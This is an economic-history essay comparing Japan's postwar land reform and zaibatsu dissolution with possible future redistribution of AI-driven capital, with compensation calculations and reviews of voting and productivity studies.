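# Twentieth-century land reforms as precedents for redistributing automated capital

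## Land reform and the question of automated capital

Land reform is a change in farmland ownership by law or force. In the twentieth century it usually transferred land from large owners to the people who farmed it. Governments of almost every kind attempted it: the British parliament in Ireland, the American occupation in Japan, the Communist Party in China and military officers in Peru. Some paid the former owners the full price, while others paid in bonds that soon lost most of their value, or paid nothing. The new owners kept their farms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but in Guatemala a coup undid the reform two years after it began.

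Automated capital, meaning AI systems, computing equipment, robots and shares in the companies that own them, earns income with little human labour. If machines come to do most of the world's work, most income will go to their owners, much as a large part of the crop once went to landlords. Land reform is the main historical case of states moving a productive asset from a few owners to many, so it offers some evidence on whether states could do the same with automated capital and what they would have to pay.

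### A village and its landlord

Under tenancy, households farm land that belongs to someone else and pay rent for it, often about half the crop. In a village where one family owns 30 hectares of rice land, ten households might farm three hectares each. If a hectare yields two tonnes of rice a year, each household harvests six tonnes and keeps three, while the landlord collects 30 tonnes without planting anything. He can charge this much because land is scarce and the households have few other ways to make a living. If one tenant refuses the terms, another family will take the plot.

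A reforming government sets a land ceiling, the most land an owner may keep. With a ceiling of three hectares, the state takes 27 of the landlord's 30 hectares and sells them to nine of the households, while the tenth goes on renting the plot that the landlord keeps. If land in the district sells for ten years' rent, or ten tonnes of rice a hectare, the state owes the landlord the value of 270 tonnes. Few governments have that much in hand, so they pay with a land bond, a promise to pay in instalments, either in money or at the value of a crop. Here the bond might run for ten years at 27 tonnes a year. Each of the nine households can cover its share by paying the state three tonnes a year, the same as its old rent, and owns its field outright after the tenth year.

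The scheme depends on a cadastre, an official register of plots, their owners and their quality or value. Without one, a landlord can put ten hectares in a cousin's name or claim the price of good paddy for a stony slope, and officials can check his claims only by asking his tenants. If the register predates the law, officials can see that the cousin acquired the land only recently.

### From land to labour to machines

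The economist Anton Korinek, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, described the Industrial Revolution as a shift from an economy based mainly on land to one based mainly on labour. About two-thirds of output now goes to pay labour, and the rest, called the capital share, goes to owners of assets. AI may provide a substitute for labour. Worry about how income is divided dates back at least to the Industrial Revolution, when, as the economist Paul Krugman recounts, David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery and concluded that it could lower wages even while total output rose.

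The division of income between labour and capital matters because people own their labour far more equally than they own anything else. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that everyone has one brain, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and be inherited. They expect ownership of AI services to be even more concentrated, since only a handful of firms can afford to train the leading models. A fall in labour's share therefore moves income from the most evenly owned source to the least evenly owned ones.

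AI also blurs the line between worker and asset. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model "artificial labour", which performs tasks like a worker but which an owner can buy, copy and accumulate like a machine. In their model, workers' savings help to finance new machines at first, so automation that cuts wages too fast can run short of funds. After a point they call breakaway, savings from machine income cover the full cost of maintaining and adding machines. Automation can then continue without workers' savings, although production may still need their work. Owners could do without workers altogether only if machines also took over every task. Landlords always needed workers, because their fields yielded nothing unless somebody worked them.

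### Trammell and Patel's argument

On 29 December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the essay at the centre of the present debate. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that inequality will probably grow in this way in the future.

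Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more, so accumulation corrects itself. The capital share in developed countries has stayed between roughly 20 and 40 percent. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, at least in the United States, firms cannot easily replace workers with capital.

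Under full automation, machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital would be abundant. People might still work, and wages might even be high, but production would no longer depend on human labor. Robots would therefore stay useful as their numbers grew, so the correction would disappear and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

The distribution of income would then follow the distribution of capital. Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The wealth figure understates the problem, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes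 nothing to an automated economy. Company shares are the relevant asset. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock and the bottom half own 1 percent, which gives a Gini coefficient above 0.9. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps to widen because the rich save a larger part of their income and earn higher returns. The higher returns come partly from the fastest-growing companies staying private and admitting only large investors. An earlier argument, which Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises, held that if everyone has equally good AI advisers, all fortunes grow at the same rate and today's ranking freezes. If instead one family's wealth grows at 8 percent a year and another's at 5 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every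 25 years. With labour no longer scarce, accumulation does nothing to raise wages and close the gap. Inequality would then grow without limit in the sense that the ratio between the top and the middle has no upper bound, even though the Gini coefficient cannot pass 1.

Their remedy is a steep tax on capital, levied worldwide because owners can shift new investment to any country that declines to join. Land, they point out, cannot be moved abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5 percent of global income, so taxing them alone would leave most of the inequality in place.

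### Objections

The main economic objection came within two weeks, from the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI may raise the capital share a good deal but denies that a rising share must reach 100 percent. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which humans have even a comparative advantage, or capital must grow without bound and dwarf the wages still being paid.

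The second route requires investors to keep finding it worthwhile to add machines, however many already exist. Each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Savers might want 3 percent a year. Advanced AI hardware, however, can lose 30 percent of its value in a year, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes older machines obsolete. The required return is then 33 percent. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

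The strength of this argument is open to dispute, because progress that makes an old chip lose its value also lets the same money buy a better one. Fast obsolescence therefore need not slow the growth of computing power. Growiec and colleagues still reach a compatible result about the eventual capital share with a different argument. In their model, the capital share approaches 100 percent only if AI can perform every essential task. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks become the bottleneck, workers move into them, and labour keeps a lasting share of income.

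The comparison with land reform does not depend on who is right about the limit. Landlords' claim to half the crop was enough to make land ownership the central political issue in much of the world. A capital share of 60 or 70 percent would be larger than that, and who owned the capital would matter just as much, even if many people still worked.

Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital can lower wages. If savers require a certain return after tax, they respond to the tax by building fewer machines, and wages fall as long as workers still use machines. A worldwide tax agreement stops owners from moving their capital but not from consuming it. This is a reason to consider transferring existing assets as well as taxing capital, although owners who expect a second transfer may also stop building machines.

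Ben Thompson raises different doubts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they can supply every material want. He also expects people to keep paying for other people's work, and finds it odd to imagine such powerful machines under the property law of 2025. The first doubt is weaker, because only people with a claim on the abundance would benefit from it, and large fortunes also buy political influence. His point about property law is stronger, because the law on land ownership changed drastically in the twentieth century, sometimes within months, and in both directions.

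### Published comparisons with land

Very little published work directly compares land reform with the redistribution of automated capital. The nearest attempt, *Land to the Landless* (2026), is a short essay on land reform in East Asia and the Indian state of Kerala. It mentions technology only in its last few lines, which compare the landlords' warnings of ruin to large technology companies' arguments against breaking up monopolies and democratising social media. It does not discuss the ownership of AI.

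Navin Girishankar proposes an "AI Homestead" policy for the United States in *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. He models it on the Homestead Act, signed by Abraham Lincoln, which gave settlers 270 million acres of public land. Girishankar acknowledges that this land came at the expense of native peoples. But the government had no landlords to buy out, so it did not face the hardest problem of twentieth-century land reform.

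A third essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), draws nearly the opposite lesson from land. It notes that before the Industrial Revolution capital meant farmland worked by tenants, and that landowners lost control of the economy as the form of capital changed. Today's asset owners could lose control of an AI economy in the same way. If so, redistribution would not protect people who received shares in the wrong assets.

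None of these essays examines what the owners of AI capital should receive in exchange for it, or what kind of state could carry out the exchange. Evidence on both questions has to come from the history of land reform and the economics of automation, two literatures that rarely cite each other.

### How to compare the cases

Four measures apply to every case: external pressure, state capacity, durability and the effective compensation rate. External pressure is force, money or threats from outside the country that advance or set back a reform. The same foreign power can do both. *Land to the Landless* recounts how American officials promoted redistribution in Japan and how, a few years later, the CIA backed the coup that ended it in Guatemala.

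State capacity is the ability to find assets, value them, collect payments and enforce decisions. It depends partly on a reliable cadastre, courts that finish their cases and officials whom landlords cannot bribe.

A reform was durable if the new owners still held the asset a generation, or about 25 years, later. It was reversed if the asset went back to its former owners, or if the recipients lost it to new owners or to the state. Ordinary sales require some judgement, because a farmer who sells his field at a fair price after 20 years has kept its value, unlike one who forfeits it to a moneylender.

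The effective compensation rate takes more explaining, because the price written into a land law says little about what owners received. It is the present value of the payments divided by the market value of the land:

e = (1/V) × Σ paymentₜ / (1 + i)ᵗ

V is the market value of what the owner lost, paymentₜ is the sum he received in year t, and i is the nominal market interest rate, at which he could otherwise have lent his money. Dividing by (1 + i)ᵗ converts each later payment into its value on the day the state took the land. An e of 1 means full compensation, and an e of 0 means confiscation.

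Suppose the state promises the full market price in ten equal yearly instalments, without interest, starting one year after the transfer. For land worth 100, each instalment is 10.

| Market interest rate | Present value of first instalment | Present value of tenth instalment | Effective compensation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 6.1 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

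The law and the price are the same in every row, and only the interest rate differs. High nominal rates usually reflect inflation. Lenders who want 5 percent a year above inflation will charge about 50 percent when prices rise by 43 percent a year. Suppose rice in the village costs 100 coins a tonne when the reform begins, so the landlord's bond pays 2,700 coins a year. If prices rise by 43 percent a year, his first instalment buys about 19 tonnes of rice and his last buys less than one. The instalments are worth about a fifth of the full price at which he sold his land. If the nine households owe the state fixed sums of money, they gain what he loses, because the real value of their instalments falls in the same proportion.

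A bond that pays in rice, or in money at the current price of rice, protects the landlord from inflation. He is still paid over ten years without interest, so at a real interest rate of 5 percent he receives 77 percent of the value.

Measuring e is difficult. Land prices often fall before a reform, when owners expect it or when the government has already capped rents, and using the depressed price as V makes the compensation look more generous than it was. Using the official interest rate as i has the same effect when the government holds that rate below inflation. In such cases the rate on private loans is a better choice for i, where records of it survive.

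## Japan buys out its farm landlords, 1945–1950

Japan's land reform moved about 38 percent of the country's farmland from landlords to tenants, most of it in 1948 and 1949. In April 1946, before the reform began, 29 percent of farmers owned no land and another 38 percent rented part of what they farmed. Rents were commonly 50 to 60 percent of the crop, according to *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu 2025), a study of how the reforms in Japan and Taiwan affected later elections. By the end of the reform, tenants worked about 10 percent of the farmland, down from 46 percent.

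### An order from the occupation

The Japanese government had regulated farmland for years before American troops arrived. A 1938 law aimed to create and protect owner-farmers. The government later froze rents at their September 1939 level, and in January 1941 it fixed land prices. In December 1945 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a first reform, which converted rents from rice to cash and set a price for land sales. But it let resident landlords keep about five cho (a cho is roughly a hectare), and few owned more than that. In one prefecture with about 68,000 cho of tenanted land, the law would have released only about 20,000.

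On 9 December 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, head of the occupation, ordered land reform in a memorandum. Agriculture ministry officials then drafted a much stronger bill under the direction of his headquarters, which approved it before the Diet passed it in October 1946. That month a British minister told the House of Commons that Japan was acting on MacArthur's directives about both farmland and the great family holding companies (Hansard 1946).

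Wolf Ladejinsky, the American who advised MacArthur on land, wanted farmers to receive land from a pro-American government before Communists could promise it to them. He favoured compulsory purchase with compensation as a peaceful alternative to the violent redistribution under way in communist countries, and he later took the same programme to Taiwan. Ladejinsky called the agriculture minister, Hiroo Wada, the true architect of the Japanese reform, but external pressure was decisive. The Supreme Court of Japan later described the reform as a continuation of the country's own policy, yet even it thought that Japan would not have done anything so drastic so quickly without Allied orders.

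The Government of Japan's *Law concerning the Special Measure for the Establishment of Owner Farmer* (1946) required the state to buy every rented field whose owner lived outside the village. Resident landlords could keep about one cho of rented land on average, or four in Hokkaido, where farms were larger. If a landlord also farmed, the fields he worked and those he rented out could not together exceed about three cho, or twelve in Hokkaido, and the state bought the rented land above that limit. Land owned by other members of his household counted as his, so he gained nothing by signing a field over to a son who lived at home. The state resold the land, normally to the tenant farming it.

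### The village land commissions

A companion act, the Government of Japan's *Law concerning the partial amendments to the Agricultural Land Adjustment Law* (1946), gave most of the work to elected commissions in each village, town and city. Tenants chose five members, landlords three and owner-farmers two, so tenants needed only one other vote for a majority, while landlords needed both owner-farmers to tie. A farmer counted as a tenant if he cultivated more than twice the area he owned, and as a landlord if he owned more than twice the area he cultivated. The commissions met in public and kept minutes that anyone could read, and a majority of the voters in any group could force a new election for its seats. Williamson's *Land Reform in Japan* (1951) notes that the government later changed the ratio of seats because so many tenants had become owners.

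Villagers elected the commissions in December 1946. Each commission drew up a purchase plan that listed each field's owner, lot number, class, area, price and date of sale. It displayed the plan for ten days, during which owners could object, and had 20 days to answer an objection. The owner then had ten days to appeal to the prefectural commission, which had another 20 to rule. Once the prefectural commission had approved the plan, the governor sent the owner a writ, and the field passed to the state on the date stated in the writ. The owner could sue over the price within a month. Tenants applied to the same village commission to buy the land, and it displayed a second plan for the resale.

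The commissions could work this fast because they rarely had to measure or value anything. The existing land register gave the area of each plot, and a commission could substitute its own figure only if the registered one was very unreasonable. Commissions could calculate the price by multiplying the official rental value in the tax records. They also had members who knew which family farmed which field, information that no register reliably showed in 1946.

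Many landlords tried to avoid having to sell by evicting tenants or passing land to others before the commission reached them. The 1946 act allowed commissions to ignore such changes and base their purchase plans on who had owned and farmed each field on 23 November 1945, five weeks before the government promulgated the first reform. A year later, the Government of Japan's *Law for the Partial Amendment of the Owner-Farmer Establishment Special Measures Law* (1947) required commissions to use the 1945 facts if a tenant who had lost his field since that date demanded it. If the commission did nothing for two months, he could take his demand to the prefecture. There were exceptions, for example where the purchase would have left the owner much poorer than the tenant.

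In October 1947 the Associated Press correspondent Tom Lambert reported that "numerous" landlords were still obstructing the reform and suing the government over its constitutionality (Lambert 1947). Grad's *Land Reform in Japan* (1948) shows tenants cultivating about 40 percent of farmland on 1 August 1947, so nearly all of the fall in tenancy came after that date.

### What landlords received

The Government of Japan's act set the price at 40 times the rental value in the land-tax assessment for paddy and 48 times for dry fields. Many accounts, including those of Chiang and colleagues and the economist Shuhei Kitamura (2022) in *Tillers of Prosperity*, describe these as multiples of the 1945 rent, which was much higher. For an average tan of paddy (a tenth of a cho), the Supreme Court of Japan gives an official rental value of 19.01 yen and a cash rent of 42.90 yen. Forty times the official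 value is 760 yen, compared with 1,716 yen for the cash rent. Kitamura also puts the price of paddy at about 760 yen, which confirms that the tax value was the base.

Officials had calculated the multiple of 40 for paddy by estimating what the land was worth to a farmer who owned it. A tan yielded two koku of rice (a koku is about 180 litres), which with some side income brought in 248.75 yen at the official prices of late 1945. After subtracting costs of 212.37 yen and a farmer's profit of 8.50 yen, they counted the remaining 27.88 yen as the return on the land. Government bonds yielded 3.68 percent, and at that rate an asset earning 27.88 yen a year is worth 757.60 yen, or 39.85 times the official rental value. For dry fields, officials scaled the paddy price down by the ratio of dry-field to paddy prices in a bank survey of March 1943, which gave just under 48 times the dry-field rental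 value.

Landlords received somewhat more than tenants paid. A similar calculation from the landlord's side, using cash rent minus taxes, gave a value of 978.53 yen for a tan of paddy. The state covered the difference between this and the tenant's price with a subsidy of about 220 yen a tan, on no more than about three cho. With the subsidy, a landlord therefore got about 980 yen a tan for land that had sold for 727 yen in the 1943 survey.

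Inflation then destroyed most of this value. Consumer prices rose by more than 610 percent in 1946 and 100 percent in 1947, according to Chiang and colleagues, and by 73 percent in 1948 and 25 percent in 1949, according to Kitamura. The government raised the official price of rice several times in these years but left the price of land unchanged. It could also pay in bonds redeemable within 30 years at 3.6 percent interest.

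The table's estimate of the effective compensation rate uses the 1943 sale price of 727 yen as the value of a tan of paddy in 1945 and assumes that this value would have kept pace with consumer prices. It also assumes 30 equal yearly payments on the bonds, no inflation after 1949 and a real interest rate of 5 percent.

| Year of payment | Price level (1945 = 1) | Value of 980 yen in 1945 yen | Effective rate, cash | Effective rate, bonds |
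|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 14.2 | 69 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1948 | 24.6 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1949 | 30.8 | 32 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weak point is the assumption about land values, since nobody could legally sell farmland at a free price in 1947. Farming costs rose along with the price of rice, so the return on land may have lagged behind other prices. As a check, the government later used multiples of 280 and 336 under the Agricultural Land Act of 1952, seven times the old ones, which would make an average tan of paddy worth about 5,300 yen. At that value, a landlord who received 980 yen in cash in 1948 or 1949 got about a fifth of what the land was worth. The effective rate for most landlords was therefore probably about 0.05, and 0.2 is a generous upper estimate.

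A landlord received about 29,400 yen for three cho of paddy, while an industrial worker earned about 100,000 yen in 1950. Tenants could pay over 30 years at 3.2 percent interest, or about 40 yen a year per tan. At late-1945 rice prices, that payment was worth about a quarter of a koku of rice, compared with a standard rent of 0.78 koku, and its value in rice fell as prices rose. Most tenants finished paying within a year or two.

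### The Supreme Court and the price

One landlord, whose dry field the state had bought in November 1947, challenged the price in the Supreme Court of Japan. The new constitution required "just compensation" when the state took private property for public use. On 23 December 1953 the court upheld the price by eleven votes to four. The majority held that just compensation meant a reasonable sum, not necessarily the market price. It noted that by 1946 the state had already frozen rents, fixed land prices and restricted sales, so a landlord's property had almost no market value.

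By this reasoning, the effective compensation rate is close to 1, because the owner lost only the value that earlier controls had left. If the controls count as part of the taking, the rate falls to the level in the table. The second reading is better for comparing countries.

Justice Mano, dissenting, argued that owners should be able to sue for the full value of their land. Higher payments would not have undone the reform, since the transfer was final either way, and he thought the whole nation should bear the cost through the budget, not just those who happened to own the land. Justice Saito pointed to the sevenfold increase in the official multiples as a sign that the old price had become too low. Justice Kuriyama, who sided with the majority, wrote that if the state nationalised an industry, it could also force individual shareholders to sell at a uniform price.

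Former owners kept trying, but in a later case the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed an appeal from another group on the ground that full ownership had passed to the state and then to the buyers. In 1965, nearly two decades after most former landlords had lost their land, the Diet voted them further payments, which the estimates above exclude. Neither the appeals nor the payments returned any land. The act of 1952 kept strict controls on farmland sales to preserve the new pattern of ownership, although Western observers had predicted that the landlords would be back as soon as the troops left.

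### How the new owners voted

Ladejinsky expected farmers who owned land to turn away from communism. Chiang and colleagues tested this with records from 6,408 Japanese villages, towns and cities. They compared the share of households in each locality that had received land, which averaged 49 percent, with votes in the 1955 general election, controlling for votes in April 1947, population and prefecture. Where the share was one standard deviation (24.5 percentage points) higher, the two conservative parties together won 1.47 points more of the vote and the Socialists 1.52 points less. The Communist vote, 1 percent nationally, hardly differed.

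Localities with more reform may have differed in other ways that affected votes. The researchers therefore used each locality's share of flat land as an instrument, a variable that affects how much land changed hands but should not affect votes in any other way. Plains suit large holdings and so had more tenants. The estimated gain for the conservatives then rises to about 6 points per standard deviation, or nearly 9 with further geographic controls. These estimates are four to six times the simple ones, a gap large enough to raise doubts about the instrument. Flat places also tend to have better roads, more industry and easier access to cities, any of which could affect votes. The shift to the right is credible, but the simple estimate is a safer guide to its size.

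A 1955 survey of 2,014 men gave a similar result. Sons of tenant farmers were 6 percentage points more likely than other men their age to prefer the conservative parties, and 11 points more likely when sons of owner-farmers were excluded from the comparison. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect passed between generations, but the reform was only a few years old, and some of the fathers may never have received land.

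For Taiwan, they used township results from four elections between 1972 and 1980, about two decades after the island's 1953 reform. Taiwan was under martial law, and the ruling party, the Kuomintang, faced mostly independent candidates. The party's vote share was 0.51 points higher for each additional percentage point of households that had received land, and 0.71 points lower for each additional point that had lost it. Instrumental-variable estimates using flat land and the 1950 share of tenants are similar. Because fewer households lost land than received it, the party should still have gained overall. At the average numbers of winners and losers, the estimated gain is about 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. There were no earlier elections to show how the same townships voted before the reform.

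The researchers conclude that land made people more conservative because owners wanted stability, since they could lose their land in an upheaval. They report that in Taiwanese surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, people in places with more land recipients agreed more often that opposition parties make politics chaotic. They did not find that people in Taiwanese townships with more reform thought better of profits or of the rich. Gratitude is a poor explanation for Japan, because all the main parties had supported the reform and a Socialist, Tetsu Katayama, was prime minister when the transfers began.

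That last result is less certain than the voting results. The surveys cover only Taiwan, some three decades after its reform and at the end of a long period of authoritarian rule. The published scale also runs from 1 for strong agreement to 4 for strong disagreement, yet the researchers read higher values as more agreement. Unless they reversed the scale before the analysis, the result is the opposite of the one they report. The desire for stability is still a plausible explanation for both countries, and the British sociologist Ronald Dore suggested something like it for Japan in 1958, but the surveys do not establish it.

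### Machines, credit and output

In *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, a 1999 World Bank paper, Kawagoe found little evidence that the reform caused Japan's post-war farm growth. Supporters of land reform often credit it with that growth, on the theory that owners work harder than tenants. The reform changed who owned the fields but not the size of farms, so small tenants became small owners who worked much as before. Kawagoe thinks the growth more likely came from better technical knowledge and the return of fertiliser and other supplies that had run short during the war. He judges the reform a political success that left serious economic problems behind.

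Kitamura looked for a longer-term effect by comparing how municipalities with different shares of owner-farmed land responded when small, cheap farm machines came on the market in the late 1950s. Where ownership was one standard deviation higher, machine use was 1.06 standard deviations higher and the share of young people in the population was 0.65 standard deviations lower, a fall of about 7 percent. A power tiller could replace family labour, and younger sons and daughters left for the cities. Farm incomes also rose.

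He also simulated the economy with the pre-war obstacles to moving workers and capital between farming and other industries still in place, and found that output per worker would have been 16 percent lower between 1947 and 1965. That figure covers all the obstacles, many of which had little to do with land ownership. The one closest to his argument, the shortage of capital in farming, would have lowered output by only about 1 percent. In 1965 that was 327 billion yen, roughly what the government had spent on the whole reform at 1965 prices.

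Kawagoe's doubt and Kitamura's findings can both be right. A machine that lets two people do the work of four does not necessarily produce more rice, but it frees the other two for factory work. It also makes sense that ownership would matter little in 1950 and more in 1960, when farmers had something new to invest in.

The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer's account is harder to reconcile with Kitamura's. In *The Fable of Land Reform*, he argued that tenancy had been a useful form of credit. A young farmer without savings could borrow money to buy a field, or rent one from a landlord who supplied the capital. Landlords, like banks choosing borrowers, had an interest in finding the most capable tenants. Ramseyer argued that the reform raised the cost of capital in farming by suppressing leases, and he found that productivity grew most slowly in the areas where the most land had changed hands.

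Kitamura finds that ownership had larger effects where more of the farm population belonged to agricultural cooperatives, then the main lenders to farmers, so owners may have replaced the landlord's capital by borrowing against their land. The law limited such borrowing because it made the land hard for a lender to sell. Under the Government of Japan's act, an owner who stopped farming a field bought in the reform had to sell it back to the state at the formula price, and other sales needed official permission. Cooperatives may also have helped in other ways, such as by organising the purchase of machines.

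Little evidence supports the claim that ownership by itself raised harvests. The evidence that it sped up mechanisation and movement to the cities is good, because Kitamura followed the same places before and after the machines arrived. Ramseyer's stronger claim, that the reform slowed farming down, relies on comparisons between areas that may have differed for other reasons, and it fits poorly with the rise in machinery and incomes. But he is right that the controls that kept landlords from returning also made it difficult for a good farmer to rent or buy a neighbour's field, which helped keep Japanese farms small.

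## Japan breaks up family holding companies, 1946–1955

While village commissions were buying out Japan's landlords, the American occupation was redistributing company shares. This makes Japan the closest historical test of redistributing industrial capital like land. The main targets were the zaibatsu, family groups that controlled much of the country's banking and industry. In 1944 four zaibatsu banks made about three-quarters of all private loans, according to *Redistributive Justice, Transformational Taxes and the Legacies of Apartheid* (2024).

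A zaibatsu was a corporate pyramid in which a family owned much or all of a holding company, which owned controlling stakes in banks, mines and factories. These firms often owned shares in one another. *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families* (Ericson 2021) puts the families' stakes in the four largest holding companies at 100 percent for Yasuda, 83 percent for Sumitomo, 64 percent for Mitsui and 48 percent for Mitsubishi. Many American officials blamed the zaibatsu for the war. Corwin Edwards, who led an American mission on the zaibatsu in January 1946, said the purpose of dissolving them was to destroy Japan's military power.

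### The commission takes the shares

MacArthur's headquarters (SCAP) first waited for a Japanese proposal. In October 1945 Yasuda's holding company offered to dissolve itself, and on 4 November the Japanese government proposed dissolving the holding companies of all four largest groups. SCAP approved the plan in general but kept full freedom to change it. From 6 November the four families could not sell or give away their property (SCAP memorandum, 1946). The Holding Company Liquidation Commission, a Japanese body under the prime minister, began work in August 1946.

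The government named 83 holding companies between September 1946 and September 1947, and 56 members of ten families in March 1947. According to *日本の株式所有の歴史的構造（２）*, Masuo's (増尾) history of Japanese share ownership, the commission liquidated 28 of the companies, which did little except own others. Another 51, including Hitachi and Matsushita Electric, had important businesses of their own, so they gave up their shareholdings and kept operating. SCAP ordered the trading companies of Mitsui and Mitsubishi to dissolve, and the state absorbed two telecommunications firms.

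Shares were much easier to seize than farmland. On 8 October 1946 commissioners left the Mitsui and Mitsubishi head offices with 46 sealed boxes of securities worth ¥1.25 billion, on two trucks escorted by military police. The commission was less thorough with the families' other property. Noda Iwajirō, a commissioner and later its chairman, refused to search for assets the families had left off their lists, or to show those lists to the tax office.

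The authorities had to find new owners for shares worth ¥18.4 billion, about 42 percent of the ¥43.7 billion of share capital in Japan at the end of 1946. The commission took ¥7.6 billion worth of these shares from the holding companies and families. Most of the rest came from institutions that the occupation had closed, taxpayers who paid in shares, and companies whose holdings broke a new antitrust law.

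### What the families received

The plan of November 1945 promised the families government bonds that they could not sell for ten years. According to Ericson, the bonds were to pay 3 percent and the families could not borrow against them. Noda's memoir says that the commission asked how the families were supposed to eat and persuaded SCAP to allow cash. The government allowed it in June 1947.

Accounts differ on how much cash the families got. Noda wrote that the commission paid them in cash for their shares. Masuo states that it paid cash only to cover taxes, debts and living costs, and gave bonds for the rest. SCAP's records suggest that the Americans intended this. Noda knew how the payments worked, but he had a reason to call them fair, since he later ran a hotel company for one of the families.

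The form of payment mattered because of inflation. On the assumptions used above for farmland bonds, a ten-year bond at 3 percent was worth about 40 percent of its face value if the state issued it in 1947, and about 85 percent if issued in 1949. Cash was better, but the families needed the commission's signature to withdraw it, and consumer prices more than doubled between 1947 and 1949.

Landlords received a price based on 1945 figures, whereas the families' compensation depended on what their shares sold for. Ericson estimates that the Mitsui families netted nearly ¥1.2 billion for holding-company shares with a paid-up value of about ¥630 million, while the Yasuda family netted ¥90 million for shares with a paid-up value of ¥145 million. Paid-up value, the money shareholders originally put into a company, is a poor guide to market value. If the shares' market value equalled their paid-up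 value in 1946 and would otherwise have kept pace with consumer prices, the effective compensation rate for cash paid in 1948 was about 0.5 for Mitsui and under 0.2 for Yasuda. Even Yasuda's rate is well above the 0.05 that most landlords probably received.

The ten families' net assets fell by 17 percent in nominal terms between December 1945 and December 1950, and by 97 percent after inflation. By those figures, prices rose about 28-fold, so cash held over the same period would have lost 96 percent of its value. Inflation therefore caused most of the families' loss. Ericson argues that, among the policies aimed at the rich, a tax cost the families more than the dissolution of their companies did.

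### The capital levy of 1946

In October 1945, the Finance Ministry proposed a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth, to pay off the war debt. SCAP then made the ministry drop its plans to tax companies' assets and the wartime growth of personal fortunes, leaving a single levy on individuals (Sekino [関野] 2020, *戦争財政の後始末*).

*The Capital Levy Law* (Government of Japan, 1946) taxed wealth held on 3 March 1946, more than eight months before the law came out, and counted most gifts made since November 1945 as still belonging to the giver. It combined the wealth of everyone in a household and exempted the first ¥100,000. The rate was 25 percent on the next ¥10,000 and rose through 14 brackets to 90 percent on anything above ¥15 million. The lowest rate in the law's schedule is 25 percent, although Ericson gives it as 10 percent.

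| Taxable household wealth | Levy | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| ¥100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| ¥200,000 | ¥41,000 | 21% |
| ¥1 million | ¥541,000 | 54% |
| ¥15 million | ¥12.1 million | 81% |
| ¥47 million | ¥40.9 million | 87% |

The last row shows the fortune that Mitsui Takanaga, head of one of the Mitsui families, declared in February 1947. About 467,000 households paid the tax, roughly 3 percent of all households, and the richest 47 paid 88.7 percent of their taxable wealth.

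Owners declared their own wealth. If an owner disputed the government's valuation of an asset, the government could make him sell it at the price he claimed, with payment in bonds, so he risked a loss if he named too low a figure. The Finance Ministry credited a rule of this kind with persuading people to declare ¥39 billion of tax by the original deadline. Taxpayers could pay from bank deposits that the government had frozen in February 1946, or hand over property if they lacked cash. By 1951 the state had collected ¥41.2 billion, including ¥11.5 billion in property, of which ¥1.2 billion was shares.

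*One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021) puts the tax's yield at over 10 percent of national income. But tax bills were based on March 1946 values, and Sekino's wholesale price figures imply that the yen lost nearly half its value by the end of that year and about six-sevenths by the end of 1947. People who owned factories or goods could pay late in yen that had lost much of their value, while some small owners had to sell property to pay, possibly to richer buyers at low prices. The Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation* shows that the government moved the revenue into the ordinary budget instead of paying off the war debt, and that inflation wiped out most of the debt.

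Eichengreen (1989) concluded in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* that capital levies succeed only in cases like occupied Japan. In a democracy, he argued, property owners delay the tax long enough to move their money abroad. O'Donovan objects that Japan's was the only levy after 1945 that Eichengreen examined, and *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026) agrees that he overlooked most of the others. In 1952 West Germany passed a 50 percent levy, payable over 30 years, which raised 71 percent of a year's national income. A levy could therefore succeed without an occupier ordering it, although West Germany too had recently lost a war and been occupied.

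### American policy changes

SCAP also wanted to split firms that were too large, whoever owned them. A December 1947 law gave the commission the power to do this, and in February 1948 it listed 325 companies for review. Together they held 65.9 percent of the paid-in capital of all Japanese companies.

By 1948 the Cold War had changed American priorities, and the US government wanted Japan to support itself again. In May a board of five Americans arrived to review the programme. It decided that the commission could split a company only if the company was clearly obstructing competition, and that owning unrelated businesses was not enough. The commission then dropped most of the cases, and the programme left the banks almost untouched. The commission found only 18 companies too large. It ordered 11 of them to split, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which became three firms. Four others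 had to sell shareholdings, and three had to give up plants.

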